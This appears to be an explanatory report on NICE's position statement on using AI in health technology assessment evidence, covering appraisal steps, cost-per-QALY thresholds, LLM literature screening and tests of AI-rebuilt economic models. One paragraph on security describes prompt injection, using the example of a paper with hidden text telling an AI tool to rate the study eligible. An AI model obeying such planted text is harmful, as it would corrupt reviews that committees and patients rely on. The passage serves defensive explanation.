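# NICE's position statement on the use of AI in evidence generation

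## What the statement is and which decisions it affects

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which medicines, devices and procedures are worth paying for, work known as health technology assessment (HTA). For most new medicines, the company that wants to sell the product supplies the evidence. On 15 August 2024, NICE published a position statement on what it expects when suppliers of evidence use artificial intelligence to produce it or write it up.

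NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) opens by predicting that AI methods will very probably inform the evidence NICE receives "in the near future". NICE saw possible gains, since software can find patterns in large datasets that human analysts miss. It also acknowledged doubts about whether the methods were appropriate, transparent and trustworthy, and concluded that suppliers needed guidance on presenting such evidence. The statement is meant to set out NICE's expectations and point suppliers to existing regulations and standards. NICE also wrote it for the people who receive submissions and have to understand and criticise the AI methods in them.

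### How a medicine gets to a decision

NICE usually assesses a new medicine through a single technology appraisal, which NICE (2022) describes in its methods manual, last updated on 31 March 2026. NICE first sets the scope, which defines the patients the appraisal covers and the existing treatments (the "comparators") the medicine will be compared with. The company then has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit its evidence on a set template. The user guide to that template, NICE's *Single technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies evaluation* (2015), has separate chapters on clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness, and an appendix on how the company found, selected and combined its studies.

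The clinical case rests on a systematic review, which finds, selects and summarises all studies that answer a set question, using rules fixed in advance. This is slow work, because more than one reviewer should assess every record the search finds, and the company has to log the studies it rejects, with reasons. NICE knows of AI being used to draft search strategies, sort studies by design and screen records for relevance. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write language and code, could also extract data from the chosen papers and write the code that pools the results, but NICE considers these uses less well established.

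Reviewers hope to find a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets a relevant comparator. Often nobody has run one. The company may then use network meta-analysis, which links separate trials through a treatment they have in common, and the committee takes the extra uncertainty into account. AI may have helped design a trial much earlier, for instance by informing the choice of entry criteria, dosage or sample size. Companies can also use it to generate an artificial control group where giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

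Real-world evidence, which is findings from routine data such as health records and registries, fills gaps that trials leave. It can show whether NHS patients resemble the trial's patients, how the disease progresses over many years, and what care costs. But doctors chose the treatments rather than assigning them at random, so a difference in outcomes may only reflect differences between the patients who received each treatment. AI can turn free-text clinical notes into usable data, link records, fill in missing values and select the patients for an analysis. It can also help estimate the treatment effect itself, which is a much more consequential use.

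All of this feeds into the economic model, which projects the costs and health effects of the treatment options over time. The model is needed to extrapolate because a trial may follow patients for two years while the treatment affects the rest of their lives. Errors in earlier steps affect the model's results. For example, if a screening tool wrongly discards a study, the pooled treatment effect shifts, and so do the years of life that the model projects. An LLM may also have written the model's code.

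NICE sends the company's submission to an external assessment group (EAG), an independent academic team that checks and criticises the evidence, rather than validating it itself. If the submission is incomplete, NICE and the EAG have 21 days from receiving it to ask questions and request further analyses, and the company has 14 days to reply. The company must provide a working model with full access to its code, and the EAG can alter and rerun it. The EAG's report goes to an independent committee, which hears from clinicians, patients and the company, mostly in public, and then agrees its recommendation in private. NICE staff stay for the private discussion but take no part in the decision.

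If the committee recommends the medicine, the NHS normally has three months to make funding available. NICE says it recommends 91% of the treatments it assesses, which number around 70 a year.

EAGs sometimes produce evidence as well as critique it. When an appraisal compares several medicines, and in all evaluations of devices and diagnostics under the manual, the EAG carries out its own assessment, with its own literature reviews and modelling. This is why the "submitting organisations" addressed in the position statement include EAGs as well as manufacturers. An EAG that uses AI in its own review has the same duties as a drug company, including declaring that use and taking responsibility for the content.

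### QALYs and the current range

The model's main output is the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, which is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it yields. NICE measures health in QALYs, and one QALY equals one year of life in full health. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a patient spends in a state of health by a "utility", a number that reflects the quality of life in that state (1 for full health, 0 for death).

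Take an invented example. On standard care, patients live four more years at a utility of 0.6, which makes 2.4 QALYs. On the new medicine they live five years at 0.7, which makes 3.5. The gain is 1.1 QALYs. If the medicine adds £33,000 to the cost of treating each patient, the cost per QALY gained is £33,000 ÷ 1.1 = £30,000. (A real model would also discount future costs and health effects, currently by 3.5% a year.)

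Suppose the five years came from extrapolation, and a more cautious curve gives four and a half. The new medicine then yields 3.15 QALYs, the gain falls to 0.75, and at the same extra cost the result is £44,000 per QALY gained. Cutting projected survival by half a year raises the cost per QALY by nearly half, so it matters who or what drew the curve and whether the EAG can check it.

Committees now apply a cost-effectiveness threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained in technology appraisals. Until spring 2026, the range was £20,000 to £30,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal (2025), in *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, reported that NICE had not formally raised the range since it was established in 1999. The government made the decision to raise it, and NICE could not apply the new figures until the Secretary of State for Health and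 Social Care directed it to. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a separate, much higher threshold, starting at £100,000.

Below £25,000, NICE normally expects the committee to base its decision on the estimate, provided it finds the estimate plausible. Above £25,000, the committee looks specifically at how certain the estimate is, at benefits the QALY doesn't capture, and at effects on health inequalities. The case has to get steadily stronger as the estimate rises above £35,000, but neither end of the range is a cut-off. So the invented medicine could be recommended at £30,000 but would probably not be at £44,000.

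Committees are normally more cautious about recommending a technology when they are less sure of the evidence, so a company could weaken its case by using an AI method that nobody else can follow, even if the result is correct.

### What counts as AI, and what falls outside

NICE acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition of AI. Its working definition is methods with "some level of adaptivity and autonomy", a phrase from the UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Roughly, software is adaptive if it gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, and autonomous if it reaches results without a person directing each step. The definition includes generative AI, which produces text, code or other data in response to a prompt, and older machine learning methods unrelated to chatbots.

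"Some level" sets no minimum, so a company with a borderline method has to judge for itself or ask NICE. The examples in the statement suggest a wide reading, as they include feature selection, in which an algorithm picks the variables for a statistical analysis. NICE adds that mentioning a use does not mean endorsing or accepting it.

The statement applies to the use of AI to produce and report evidence, but not to the evaluation of products that themselves run on AI, which NICE calls AI-enabled technologies. NICE counts 17 published evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023. One concerned DERM, a system that assesses skin lesions in patients whom doctors have referred with suspected skin cancer. If an EAG used an LLM to screen the published studies of DERM, the statement would cover the screening, but not the question of whether DERM assesses skin lesions well enough for the NHS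 to use it.

### How much weight it carries

A position statement ranks below the methods manual. In the February 2026 slides *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, Raphael Sonabend-Friend, NICE's associate director for real-world evidence methods, described the manuals as "our methods" and a position statement as preliminary guidance for methods still in development. The manual allows committees and stakeholders to depart from NICE's additional resources and advice where they think it appropriate. The position statement contains no penalty for submissions that ignore it.

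A company cannot safely ignore the statement. It gives EAGs and committee members a list of things to look for, and they already have ways to act on what they find. They can ask clarification questions and examine the model's code, and a committee can give weak evidence little weight. The statement's practical effect depends on their using these means, so it will vary with how closely a given EAG looks.

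NICE would need a modular update to make any of the statement part of the manual's own methods. A modular update reviews one limited subject and may lead to a change in the manual. Under the framework NICE uses in 2026, anyone with an interest can propose a subject through an online form that opens for about two months a year. An internal panel shortlists subjects and recommends candidates, and NICE then decides in its business planning which of them it has the resources to pursue. A working group reviews the evidence, drafts the change and consults the public where the law or good practice calls for it. NICE's board has to approve major departures from existing methods unless it delegates the decision. NICE can also start an update without the panel's selection.

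Under the framework, when a subject is important but the evidence is too thin to support a change to the manual, NICE can produce something else instead, such as a position statement. AI methods fit this description rather well in 2024, and apparently still do in 2026. NICE's *Modular updates 2026* (2026), a progress report from June, lists five updates under way and four completed, including the new cost-effectiveness range, and none concerns AI.

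NICE can take years to move from a position statement to a change in its manuals. *Position statements*, NICE's list of these documents, includes one on how to score the EQ-5D-5L, a quality-of-life questionnaire. NICE last updated that statement in October 2019 and did not consult on adding a newer UK scoring set to its manuals until April and May 2026.

### The statement of intent of November 2024

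On 14 November 2024, three months after the position statement, NICE published a companion document and asked readers to consider the two together. NICE (2024) called it a statement of intent for AI, not a strategy or "a rigid workplan". It is broader than the position statement. As well as guidance for those who use AI to generate evidence, it covers the evaluation of AI-based products, which the position statement leaves out, and NICE's own use of AI to speed up its internal work.

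In its statement of intent, NICE says it intends to write fuller guidance on AI in evidence generation that will "build on and supersede" the position statement. Its planned preparation included gathering expert advice on current practice, running case studies in systematic reviews and economic modelling, and working out how to judge the quality and reliability of AI-generated evidence. NICE set no date for the new guidance.

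Both documents were still in force in February 2026, when Sonabend-Friend presented them as current guidance. In the same presentation, Sonabend-Friend asked the audience what further guidance it needed, with options ranging from technical documents for hands-on analysts to a broader scientific framework. NICE has since planned a methods framework for 2027. In the meantime, it has reworded parts of the position statement, mainly on economic models, although the web page is still labelled version 1.0 and dated 15 August 2024.

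## What the statement asks of those who use AI

NICE sets out its demands on users of AI in sixteen numbered paragraphs of *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, the central chapter of the position statement. It words nearly all of these demands as things that submitting organisations "should" do. It uses "must" for only one reporting duty, which concerns AI that extracts and curates real-world data.

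### Before the work starts

A company or EAG must first show that AI is worth using. NICE names several risks, including biased algorithms, weaker human oversight and results that non-experts cannot follow, and concludes that organisations should use AI only where there is "demonstrable value from doing so". The statement does not define value. Saving weeks on a literature review would presumably count, as would predicting survival more accurately, but "demonstrable" suggests that the organisation needs some comparison between AI and the usual method.

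NICE also asks organisations to present a more common and explainable method first if it is "potentially robust", and to use the less transparent method as a supplement. For example, a company might be able to adjust for differences between patients with either a standard regression or a combination of machine learning models. If the regression is defensible, the company should present that result first, so the committee can see how far the answer depends on the opaque method. The rule is harder to apply to a literature review, where the explainable alternative to an LLM is a person reading the same abstracts. Having someone do that first would remove most of the reason for using the LLM, and NICE does not explain how the rule works in such a case. Whatever the method, NICE wants the organisation to justify it, set out its assumptions and consider whether the results are plausible.

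Organisations should also discuss their plans with NICE, early on through its advice service and later with its technical teams. A company that first hears of an objection in the EAG's clarification questions has 14 days to reply, which is probably too little time to redo a large review by hand.

The organisation also has to work out which laws apply to its use of AI, including data protection law, and make sure that its algorithms, datasets and data processing are fit for purpose. NICE wants it to establish whether it may put copyrighted material into the tool, whether it needs a business licence for the tool, and who owns the output. Anyone using NICE's own content for AI purposes needs NICE's approval and a licence, and has to pay a fee for international use.

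### Oversight and disclosure

NICE's central principle is "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement", with a "capable and informed" human in the loop. This rules out a junior employee who approves whatever the software produces. But NICE does not say how much of the output this person has to check, or at which step. One company might have a reviewer check every decision an LLM makes, while another checks a sample of one in fifty, and both could say they kept a human in the loop. An EAG can therefore learn much more from a description of what the human did than from the phrase "human in the loop".

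For example, NICE asks for "careful technical and external validation", with the results in the submission, but does not define either kind. Roughly, technical validation checks that the tool works as intended, and external validation checks that it still works on data from outside its development. NICE's own experiments give a better idea of what it means. In the February 2026 slides, Sonabend-Friend outlined a process in which staff define their metrics in advance, split the data, tune the model on one part, test it on independent data and compare it with a human.

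The organisation should declare that it used AI, explain why it chose the method and report how it applied it, including the human input. It remains accountable for everything in the submission, so it cannot blame the software vendor if an LLM invents a citation.

NICE also expects organisations to list the risks they identified and the steps they took to address them. A separate paragraph on security covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a system relies on) and prompt injection (slipping malicious instructions into the text that a model reads). An LLM that screens studies is exposed to prompt injection because it reads documents that strangers wrote. A paper could, for instance, contain hidden text instructing any AI tool to rate the study as eligible. Organisations should provide evidence of their security measures.

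Finally, other people have to be able to follow the account. NICE acknowledges that this is difficult with "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It asks for lay language, references for the tools used and, where they exist, tools that help explain a model's output.

### PALISADE and TRIPOD+AI

NICE leaves much of the detail to outside checklists. For clinical evidence, it relies most on PALISADE, to justify the use of AI, and TRIPOD+AI, to explain how a model was developed. It also refers to guidance from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, and to the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard.

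The PALISADE checklist comes from a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Padula, Kreif and Vanness (2022), in *Machine Learning Methods in Health Economics and Outcomes Research*, identified five uses for machine learning in the field: selecting patients for a study, finding the variables that influence outcomes, predicting outcomes, estimating causal effects and building economic models. They worried that acting on the results would be risky if it was unclear how the methods had reached them. The checklist's headings include purpose, appropriateness, limitations, implementation, data characteristics and explainability. An author who follows it has to say what the method is for, why it suits the question and where it falls short.

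*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is narrower and much more detailed. It sets out 27 items, with 52 subitems, for studies of prediction models, which mostly estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will have some outcome later. Researchers have to describe the development and evaluation data separately, justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing data and report every step in building the model. They have to give confidence intervals for performance estimates, including those for key subgroups of patients. They also have to give the full model in enough detail for outsiders to test it, or state the restrictions on access.

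Neither checklist measures quality. Collins and colleagues say theirs "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers elsewhere for one. A company could complete every item and still have a poor model, though an EAG would find the faults sooner with the completed checklist.

TRIPOD+AI and PALISADE also fit some uses of AI better than others. A company that predicts survival from health records can follow TRIPOD+AI item by item. For an LLM that sorts abstracts, items such as the treatments patients received or the length of follow-up have no obvious counterpart. PALISADE appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. An ISPOR working group later wrote a checklist specifically for LLMs, and *ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) presented it as filling a gap in reporting standards.

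### Systematic reviews

NICE rates data extraction and meta-analysis code as less well established than searching and screening, but gives no reason in *How this position statement was developed*, the chapter that goes through possible uses one by one. The same duties apply to all of these uses.

Suppose a company's search finds 5,000 records, of which 100 are eligible for the review. An LLM screens the titles and abstracts and discards the records it classifies as irrelevant. Its sensitivity, the share of eligible records that it keeps, is 95%, so it keeps 95 and misses five. If it also discards 90% of the 4,900 ineligible records, it keeps the other 490, and the reviewers have 585 papers to read in full instead of 5,000 abstracts to sort.

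An EAG needs to see the sensitivity separately, because the overall accuracy of 90.1% is almost useless. A program that discarded every record would be 98% accurate but would find none of the relevant ones.

To meet the duty to declare, the company would have to state that an LLM did the first screening, explain why it chose an LLM over human reviewers alone and describe what people did before and after. In practice it should also give the model's version, the date of access, the prompt wording and the settings, all of which Fleurence and colleagues recommend recording so that others can try to reproduce the result. It should also report how many records each prompt contained. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested four models on 790 references because it was uncertain how well LLMs screen many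 references at once.

Validation is harder because, in a real review, nobody would know that there are 100 eligible records or that five are missing. The company has to estimate sensitivity from records that people have also judged. If two reviewers label a random 1,000 of the 5,000 records, they should find about 20 eligible ones. If the LLM kept 19 of those, its estimated sensitivity is again 95%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the LLM could be missing anywhere from one to more than twenty eligible records in the whole set.

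Checking a sample of the discarded records helps even less. The five missed records are among 4,415 discards, and a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 70% of the time.

NICE sets no pass mark for sensitivity or any other measure, so the EAG and the committee have to judge whether a figure such as 95% is good enough. This makes some sense, because missing five reports of small studies may change nothing, while missing one pivotal trial could change the whole appraisal. But a company cannot know in advance whether its screening will be acceptable, which is a good reason to talk to NICE early. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), which are advisory and cover economic modelling, recommend comparing AI with typical human error rates as well as with an ideal benchmark. That seems just as reasonable for screening, since human reviewers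 also miss studies.

Recent measurements of sensitivity fall on both sides of 95%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (August 2026) compared three LLMs with human reviewers, using prompts refined to prioritise sensitivity. It covered five reviews, with 11,389 records in total and 20 to 70 eligible studies per review. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review, and cut the workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work, up to 99%, but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. All three models were old by the time the study came out, so newer ones may well do better. But a company should test its own tool on its own review, because results varied so much that a sensitivity figure from someone else's review is weak evidence.

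In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small open-weight model (1.2 billion parameters) for a single review. On 8,277 records, it agreed with the human coder 86.40% of the time, kept 91.18% of the eligible studies and correctly rejected 86.38% of the others. These percentages imply that only about 34 records were eligible, so the model found 31 and missed three, while wrongly keeping more than 1,100. It gave identical answers on every run, which helps with reproducibility. An EAG presented with such figures would also want to know how many of the 8,277 records were in the model's training data.

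These sensitivities apply to a single round of screening. Reviewers normally screen twice, first on abstracts and then on full papers, and if an LLM does both, the losses add up. With 95% sensitivity at each stage, the hypothetical review would lose about ten of its 100 studies instead of five.

An LLM used for data extraction might read a trial report and return the number of patients in each arm, the hazard ratio and its confidence interval. It could swap the two arms or take a figure from the wrong subgroup. Such errors can do great damage, but they are easier to catch than a missed study because a reviewer can compare each number with the paper. For a review with 30 included studies, checking every number is realistic. Meta-analysis code needs a different check, since it can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. An analyst can run it on a published dataset with a known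 answer, or have a colleague write the analysis independently and compare the results.

The licensing duty also affects extraction more than most other tasks, because extraction usually means giving the tool whole papers that publishers own. In its 2025 principles, NICE advised caution about using generative AI for systematic reviews because of unresolved copyright and licensing issues. Copyright also affects NICE's own literature reviews. Under its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, drafting a plan to test AI tools for those reviews depends on copyright approval.

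### Trials and real-world data

NICE considers any AI approach used in a trial to be part of that trial, and says the submission should give full details of it. A company may therefore need records of AI use from years before its submission.

Those details can affect how a committee interprets the result. NICE gives the example of software that searches health records for people who meet the entry criteria and "have highest potential for benefit". A trial that recruits such people may show a larger effect than the NHS would see in its ordinary patients. AI could also make trial participants more like those ordinary patients, and NICE mentions using it to avoid excluding people for reasons that don't affect how they respond to treatment. An EAG cannot tell which happened unless the company explains what the software selected for.

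Organisations working with real-world data often use AI before the analysis begins, to extract or curate the data. NICE says they must report any such use in detail, as part of the data suitability assessment that its real-world evidence framework already requires.

Selecting patients from free-text notes shows why this step needs scrutiny. *R WE ready for reimbursement* (Simpson and Ramagopalan, 2022), a commentary by two employees of the drug company Roche on the PALISADE report, described the usual procedure. People label some records by hand and train a model on them. The model then estimates every other patient's probability of being eligible, and people read in full only the records above a cut-off. This saves reading, but a strict cut-off leaves out many patients who belong in the study. If those patients differ from the rest, perhaps because their notes are shorter or their disease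 is milder, the sample is biased before the analysis begins.

Simpson and Ramagopalan pointed to work by the company Flatiron Health on metastatic breast cancer, in which patients chosen with an algorithm's help had the same average outcomes and characteristics as patients chosen by hand alone. A company could include a comparison of this kind in its suitability assessment.

### Estimating treatment effects

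NICE singles out the use of AI to estimate comparative treatment effects (how much better patients do on one treatment than on another) as higher-risk because these estimates are "very influential". An error in the treatment effect directly affects the cost per QALY gained, much as the shorter survival estimate did in the earlier invented example.

The danger is greatest when the estimate comes from real-world data, where doctors chose who got which treatment. Analysts must adjust for everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and machine learning can help them find those variables and model complicated relationships between them. Padula and colleagues discuss methods including double-debiased estimation. In a common version, one model predicts each patient's outcome from their characteristics, and another predicts which treatment they received. The analyst then subtracts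 each prediction from the actual value and measures how the two differences vary together.

No algorithm can adjust for something that nobody recorded. If doctors gave the new drug to patients who looked fitter, and fitness is not in the records, the drug will look better than it is. An algorithm that picks variables for their predictive power can also pick the wrong ones. A dose reduction during treatment may predict survival very well, but it is partly a result of the treatment, so adjusting for it can remove some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

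NICE asks for several checks, which catch different errors. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the choices behind the estimate, such as the set of variables or the algorithm's settings, or assumes an unrecorded difference between the groups, and sees whether the conclusion still holds. This reveals when a result depends on a single choice, but not when every version of the analysis shares the same flaw.

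Triangulation can reveal a bias shared by analyses of the same data, because it brings in other methods and other evidence. For example, a machine learning analysis of health records might find that a drug adds eight months of life, while a conventional regression on the same records finds seven and a randomised trial in similar patients finds two. The first two results are close, but the analyses behind them probably share a bias that the trial avoided.

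Outcome-blind simulation tests the method before anyone looks at the real outcomes. The analysts can keep the real patients' characteristics and treatments but generate artificial outcomes with a treatment effect they choose, say three months. They then run the method many times. If it returns five months on average, either the method is biased in this setting or the code is wrong. They can also check whether its 95% confidence intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Because the analysts fix the plan in advance and never see the real outcomes, they cannot pick whichever method makes the drug look best. NICE wants people to conduct the simulations independently, though it introduces the whole request with "ideally". The request is not limited to treatment effects. A simulation includes only the biases that somebody thought to build in, so it can miss others.

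### What NICE knows about actual use

All of this depends on submitting organisations declaring their use of AI, and NICE's public remarks give only a rough idea of how many do. NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory tests new assessment methods outside live appraisals. In October 2025 it published *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling*, which reported that NICE had "not knowingly been presented with" company economic models developed using generative AI. In its plan for 2026/27, by contrast, NICE says it believes that industry is using AI "across several HTA use cases".

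The two statements are compatible. The first is limited to one kind of AI in one part of a submission, and to uses NICE knew about, so it would still hold if a company had screened its literature with an LLM or used machine learning on health records. The second is a belief about AI of any kind in any HTA task, and NICE gives no figures to support it. Neither document includes a count of the AI uses that companies have declared in the committee papers NICE publishes, so the rate of disclosure is unclear.

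The word "knowingly" also matters. A table of extracted trial results looks the same whether a person or an LLM filled it in, so an EAG that finds an error often cannot tell which made it.

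## Generative AI in economic models: NICE's tests and the revised text

In 2025 NICE had two outside firms use generative AI to adapt, check and rebuild existing economic models. It then rewrote the part of the position statement that deals with cost-effectiveness.

Most of the models in these tests are Markov models. A Markov model divides patients among a fixed set of health states, such as mild, moderate and severe dementia, and moves a share of them between states in each period. Every state has a cost and a utility, so the model can add up costs and QALYs over the patients' lives.

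### What AI could do at each stage

NICE divides the work into six stages. The uses of AI in the right-hand column come from the current web text of the statement.

| Stage | What the modeller does | What NICE thinks AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Chooses the health states and the possible moves between them | Suggest a structure, or find patterns in data on how a disease progresses |
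| Parameter estimation | Finds a number for every probability, cost and utility | Inform the choice of inputs from large or varied datasets |
| Construction | Builds the spreadsheet or writes the code | Write and calibrate the code, or adapt a model to new data or comparators |
| Validation | Looks for errors and compares the results with other evidence | Rebuild an existing model, so that people can compare the two |
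| Analysis | Runs the model repeatedly with different inputs | Shorten the computing time of slow simulations |
| Reporting | Describes the methods and results | Draft the report |

Building models faster could improve a submission as well as save time. A model's result depends partly on its structure, and modellers can only find out how much by building alternatives. If an LLM writes the code, they have time to build several. But a company could also build many versions and submit the one that makes its medicine look best. NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) reports that people at the HTA Lab's workshops raised this worry and thought such cherry-picking would be hard to detect.

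### The evidence before NICE's tests

The HTA Lab started with a systematic review, *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI in health economic evaluation* (Sharp, Lokuge and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers searched six databases and hand-searched ISPOR's conference presentations. They found 25 eligible studies: 18 primary studies, six narrative reviews and one expert opinion. Over 90% were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors.

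The abstracts reported promising speed and accuracy, but NICE saw a high risk of bias and advised caution. Abstracts are too short to describe prompts, settings or failed runs in much detail, and a firm promoting a tool has little incentive to discuss them.

NICE's own tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Value Analytics Labs ran two and Estima Scientific ran the third. Each firm tested its own technology, so each had a commercial interest in good results. NICE's report leaves the prompt details to future publications, so an outsider could not repeat the tests from it. To its credit, NICE published the bad figures along with the good ones.

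### Adapting a US Alzheimer's model

Companies often build one global model and then adapt it for each country. Value Analytics Labs tried this with AI, using a US model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The model came from a report by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US body that assesses the value of medicines. Value Analytics Labs' tool, ValueGen.AI, first had to rebuild the model from that report.

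The rebuilt model gave $360,000 per QALY gained, 53% higher than the published figure of $236,000. NICE thinks the likely cause was that the two versions used different base costs for each age. Both versions multiply the base cost by a factor for each health state, so a wrong base cost affects every state.

The same tool produced a closer result in another study. In *Feasibility of Replicating a Published Health Economic Model From an ICER Report* (the initials are the US institute's), Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues (2025) obtained $279,637 against a published $254,000, an error of 10.1%. The published figure differs from NICE's, presumably because the institute ran more than one analysis. The extra cost was 4.6% too low and the QALY gain 14% too low. The report did not explicitly state the general population's costs, which fits NICE's explanation of the larger error. It also lacked a detailed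 age distribution, so the team used the mean age, and someone had to enter the patients' starting health states by hand.

Value Analytics Labs nevertheless considered the $360,000 version fit for purpose because the aim was adaptation. Nobody had set an accuracy threshold in advance.

Experts then chose five inputs to localise: the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and disease progression. The tool looked for UK sources and updated the code once the inputs were final. The UK version gave £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY gained, depending on whether utilities varied with age.

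It is unclear whether these figures are right. They are higher than those in NICE's final draft guidance on lecanemab, but the models may have used different comparators or treatment pathways, and NICE lacked the information to find the cause. The tool had replaced the US costs by then, so the original error may have disappeared, but NICE doesn't report checking. The test therefore shows that the tool can do much of the work of an adaptation if experts choose the inputs and resolve ambiguities, but not that the answer is accurate.

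### Checking an asthma model

NICE's guideline team has a checklist for finding logical and mathematical errors in its models. Many items involve changing an input and checking whether the output responds as it should. For instance, if the modeller sets every utility to zero, the model should produce zero QALYs.

Value Analytics Labs automated the checklist for an Excel model that compares two ways of managing asthma. People specified which inputs to change, a Python program changed them, and OpenAI's o4-mini compared the new results with the old ones to determine whether the Excel model had passed.

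The model passed 12 of the 14 items, the same 12 on which a human economist had earlier passed it. It failed the zero-utility test because a person had forgotten to reset a table of utilities by age and sex, but passed after the set-up was corrected. The other item did not apply because the intervention had no adverse events, so *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* (Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as 12 of 13.

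This is the cleanest of the three results, but it came from the easiest test. The asthma model had already passed NICE's quality checks, so a tool that approved everything would have scored almost as well. It is encouraging that the LLM detected the one anomaly it encountered. A harder test would be to plant known errors in a model and count how many the tool finds. NICE also left out more demanding checks, such as swapping the inputs of the two treatments or altering survival curves.

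### Rebuilding a guideline model

Estima Scientific was going to rebuild NICE's lung cancer model, but that model was still under review for publication, so NICE switched to a Markov model from its guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms.

Estima described the model in a Word document and put its inputs in an Excel file, taking both from NICE's published report. Estima's software then prompted an LLM to write the model in the programming language R, one small part at a time, and to run and check each part. Estima tried three LLMs.

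Total costs and QALYs deviated from the original model's by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o could not complete the task. The rebuilt model still supported the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness, and a line-by-line human check found three errors in 1,500 lines of code. The run with Sonnet 3.7 took 24 minutes.

Estima blamed most of the deviation on different assumptions and modelling approaches, not the coding errors. This is plausible, since a written outline leaves many choices open, but it is not very reassuring, because a reviewer who only looks for programming mistakes will miss a bad assumption. Estima's software produced a report listing the assumptions. People at the workshop praised its clarity but found a major assumption missing. The software also gave no reasons for the assumptions it listed.

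NICE called the deviations substantial and warned that they could matter in other cases. It did not say whether the totals were too high or too low, or how far off they were for each treatment.

That detail matters because a committee's decision depends on the differences between treatments. Suppose a new medicine costs £50,000 per patient and yields 6 QALYs, while the existing treatment costs £30,000 and yields 5. The new medicine costs an extra £20,000 per QALY gained. If the model overstates the new medicine's cost by 23%, that cost becomes £61,500 and the result rises to £31,500 per QALY gained. This error in one total moves the medicine from below NICE's range into the upper part of it.

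But if the model overstates all four totals by 23%, the extra cost becomes £24,600 and the gain becomes 1.23 QALYs, so the result is still £20,000 per QALY. If it understates only the new medicine's QALYs by 23%, they fall to 4.62, and the medicine appears to be worse for patients than the existing treatment. A 23% error in the totals therefore doesn't show how wrong the result is. An EAG should ask for the errors in the extra cost and the QALY gain, not just in the totals.

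### How much time AI saves

Value Analytics Labs thought an adaptation could take about 30 minutes once the system was ready, and Estima said its inputs took less than 30 minutes to prepare. But Estima had spent around three months developing its software, and Value Analytics Labs described its initial set-up as time-intensive. Value Analytics Labs did not formally measure error rates or the time needed to correct errors.

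NICE acknowledged that it did not know whether the savings would remain once it counted the hours people spent supervising the work. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (2026), a review presented in May, found the same gap in other research, where no study reported the upfront time experts spent designing the prompts and software.

### Tests with newer LLMs

The LLMs in NICE's tests are now old, so GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence of what a company could do today. Several tests from 2026 used newer LLMs, and the best results are much better than NICE's.

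In *Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Agent-Based AI Tool Claude Code*, presented in May 2026, Imre, Németh and Nagy used an ordinary programming tool with no special prompts for health economics. Claude Code rebuilt a Swedish model of dementia prevention from the published paper and its supplement within an hour, for less than $2. The rebuilt model estimated a gain of 0.044 QALYs per person, against 0.043 in the original, and most other results were within about 3% of the original's. Two of the three researchers worked at a university, so this is one of the less commercial tests.

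Other results are mixed. Hirst and Yakob, in *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools to Support Health Economic Model Replication* (November 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same prompt and two published economic models. On a simple model of pain treatment, Claude got the costs right to within about 0.1%, while GPT-5.5 underestimated them by 10% to 18% because it misinterpreted the treatment duration.

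Their second model, for cancer, shows that accurate totals can hide errors in the QALY gain. Both LLMs reproduced total QALYs almost exactly, but across three versions of the model, Claude's estimates of the gain were between 97.7% and 105.8% of the published figure, and GPT-5.5's were between 82.5% and 103.7%. If the extra cost were right, estimating the gain at 82.5% of its true value would raise the estimated cost per QALY gained from £30,000 to about £36,400.

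Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models* (November 2026), reported a similar pattern for their own company's tool. Across seven models, four of which they had created, the average error was 0.1% for QALYs and 0.6% for costs. For net monetary benefit, which converts QALYs into money and subtracts the costs, the error reached 19% in one case.

The consultancy PharmaQuant reported the least favourable test results. In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-In) for Building Health Economic Models* (November 2026), Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues had Claude rebuild four models in Excel, three times each. Claude extracted over 90% of the inputs correctly, but some of its errors were critical, including wrong survival parameters. It also handled discounting and period length inconsistently. Its accuracy for the QALY gain was 66% at best. Unlike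 NICE, Gupta and colleagues recorded the human time, and found that an experienced modeller needed four to eight hours from start to finish.

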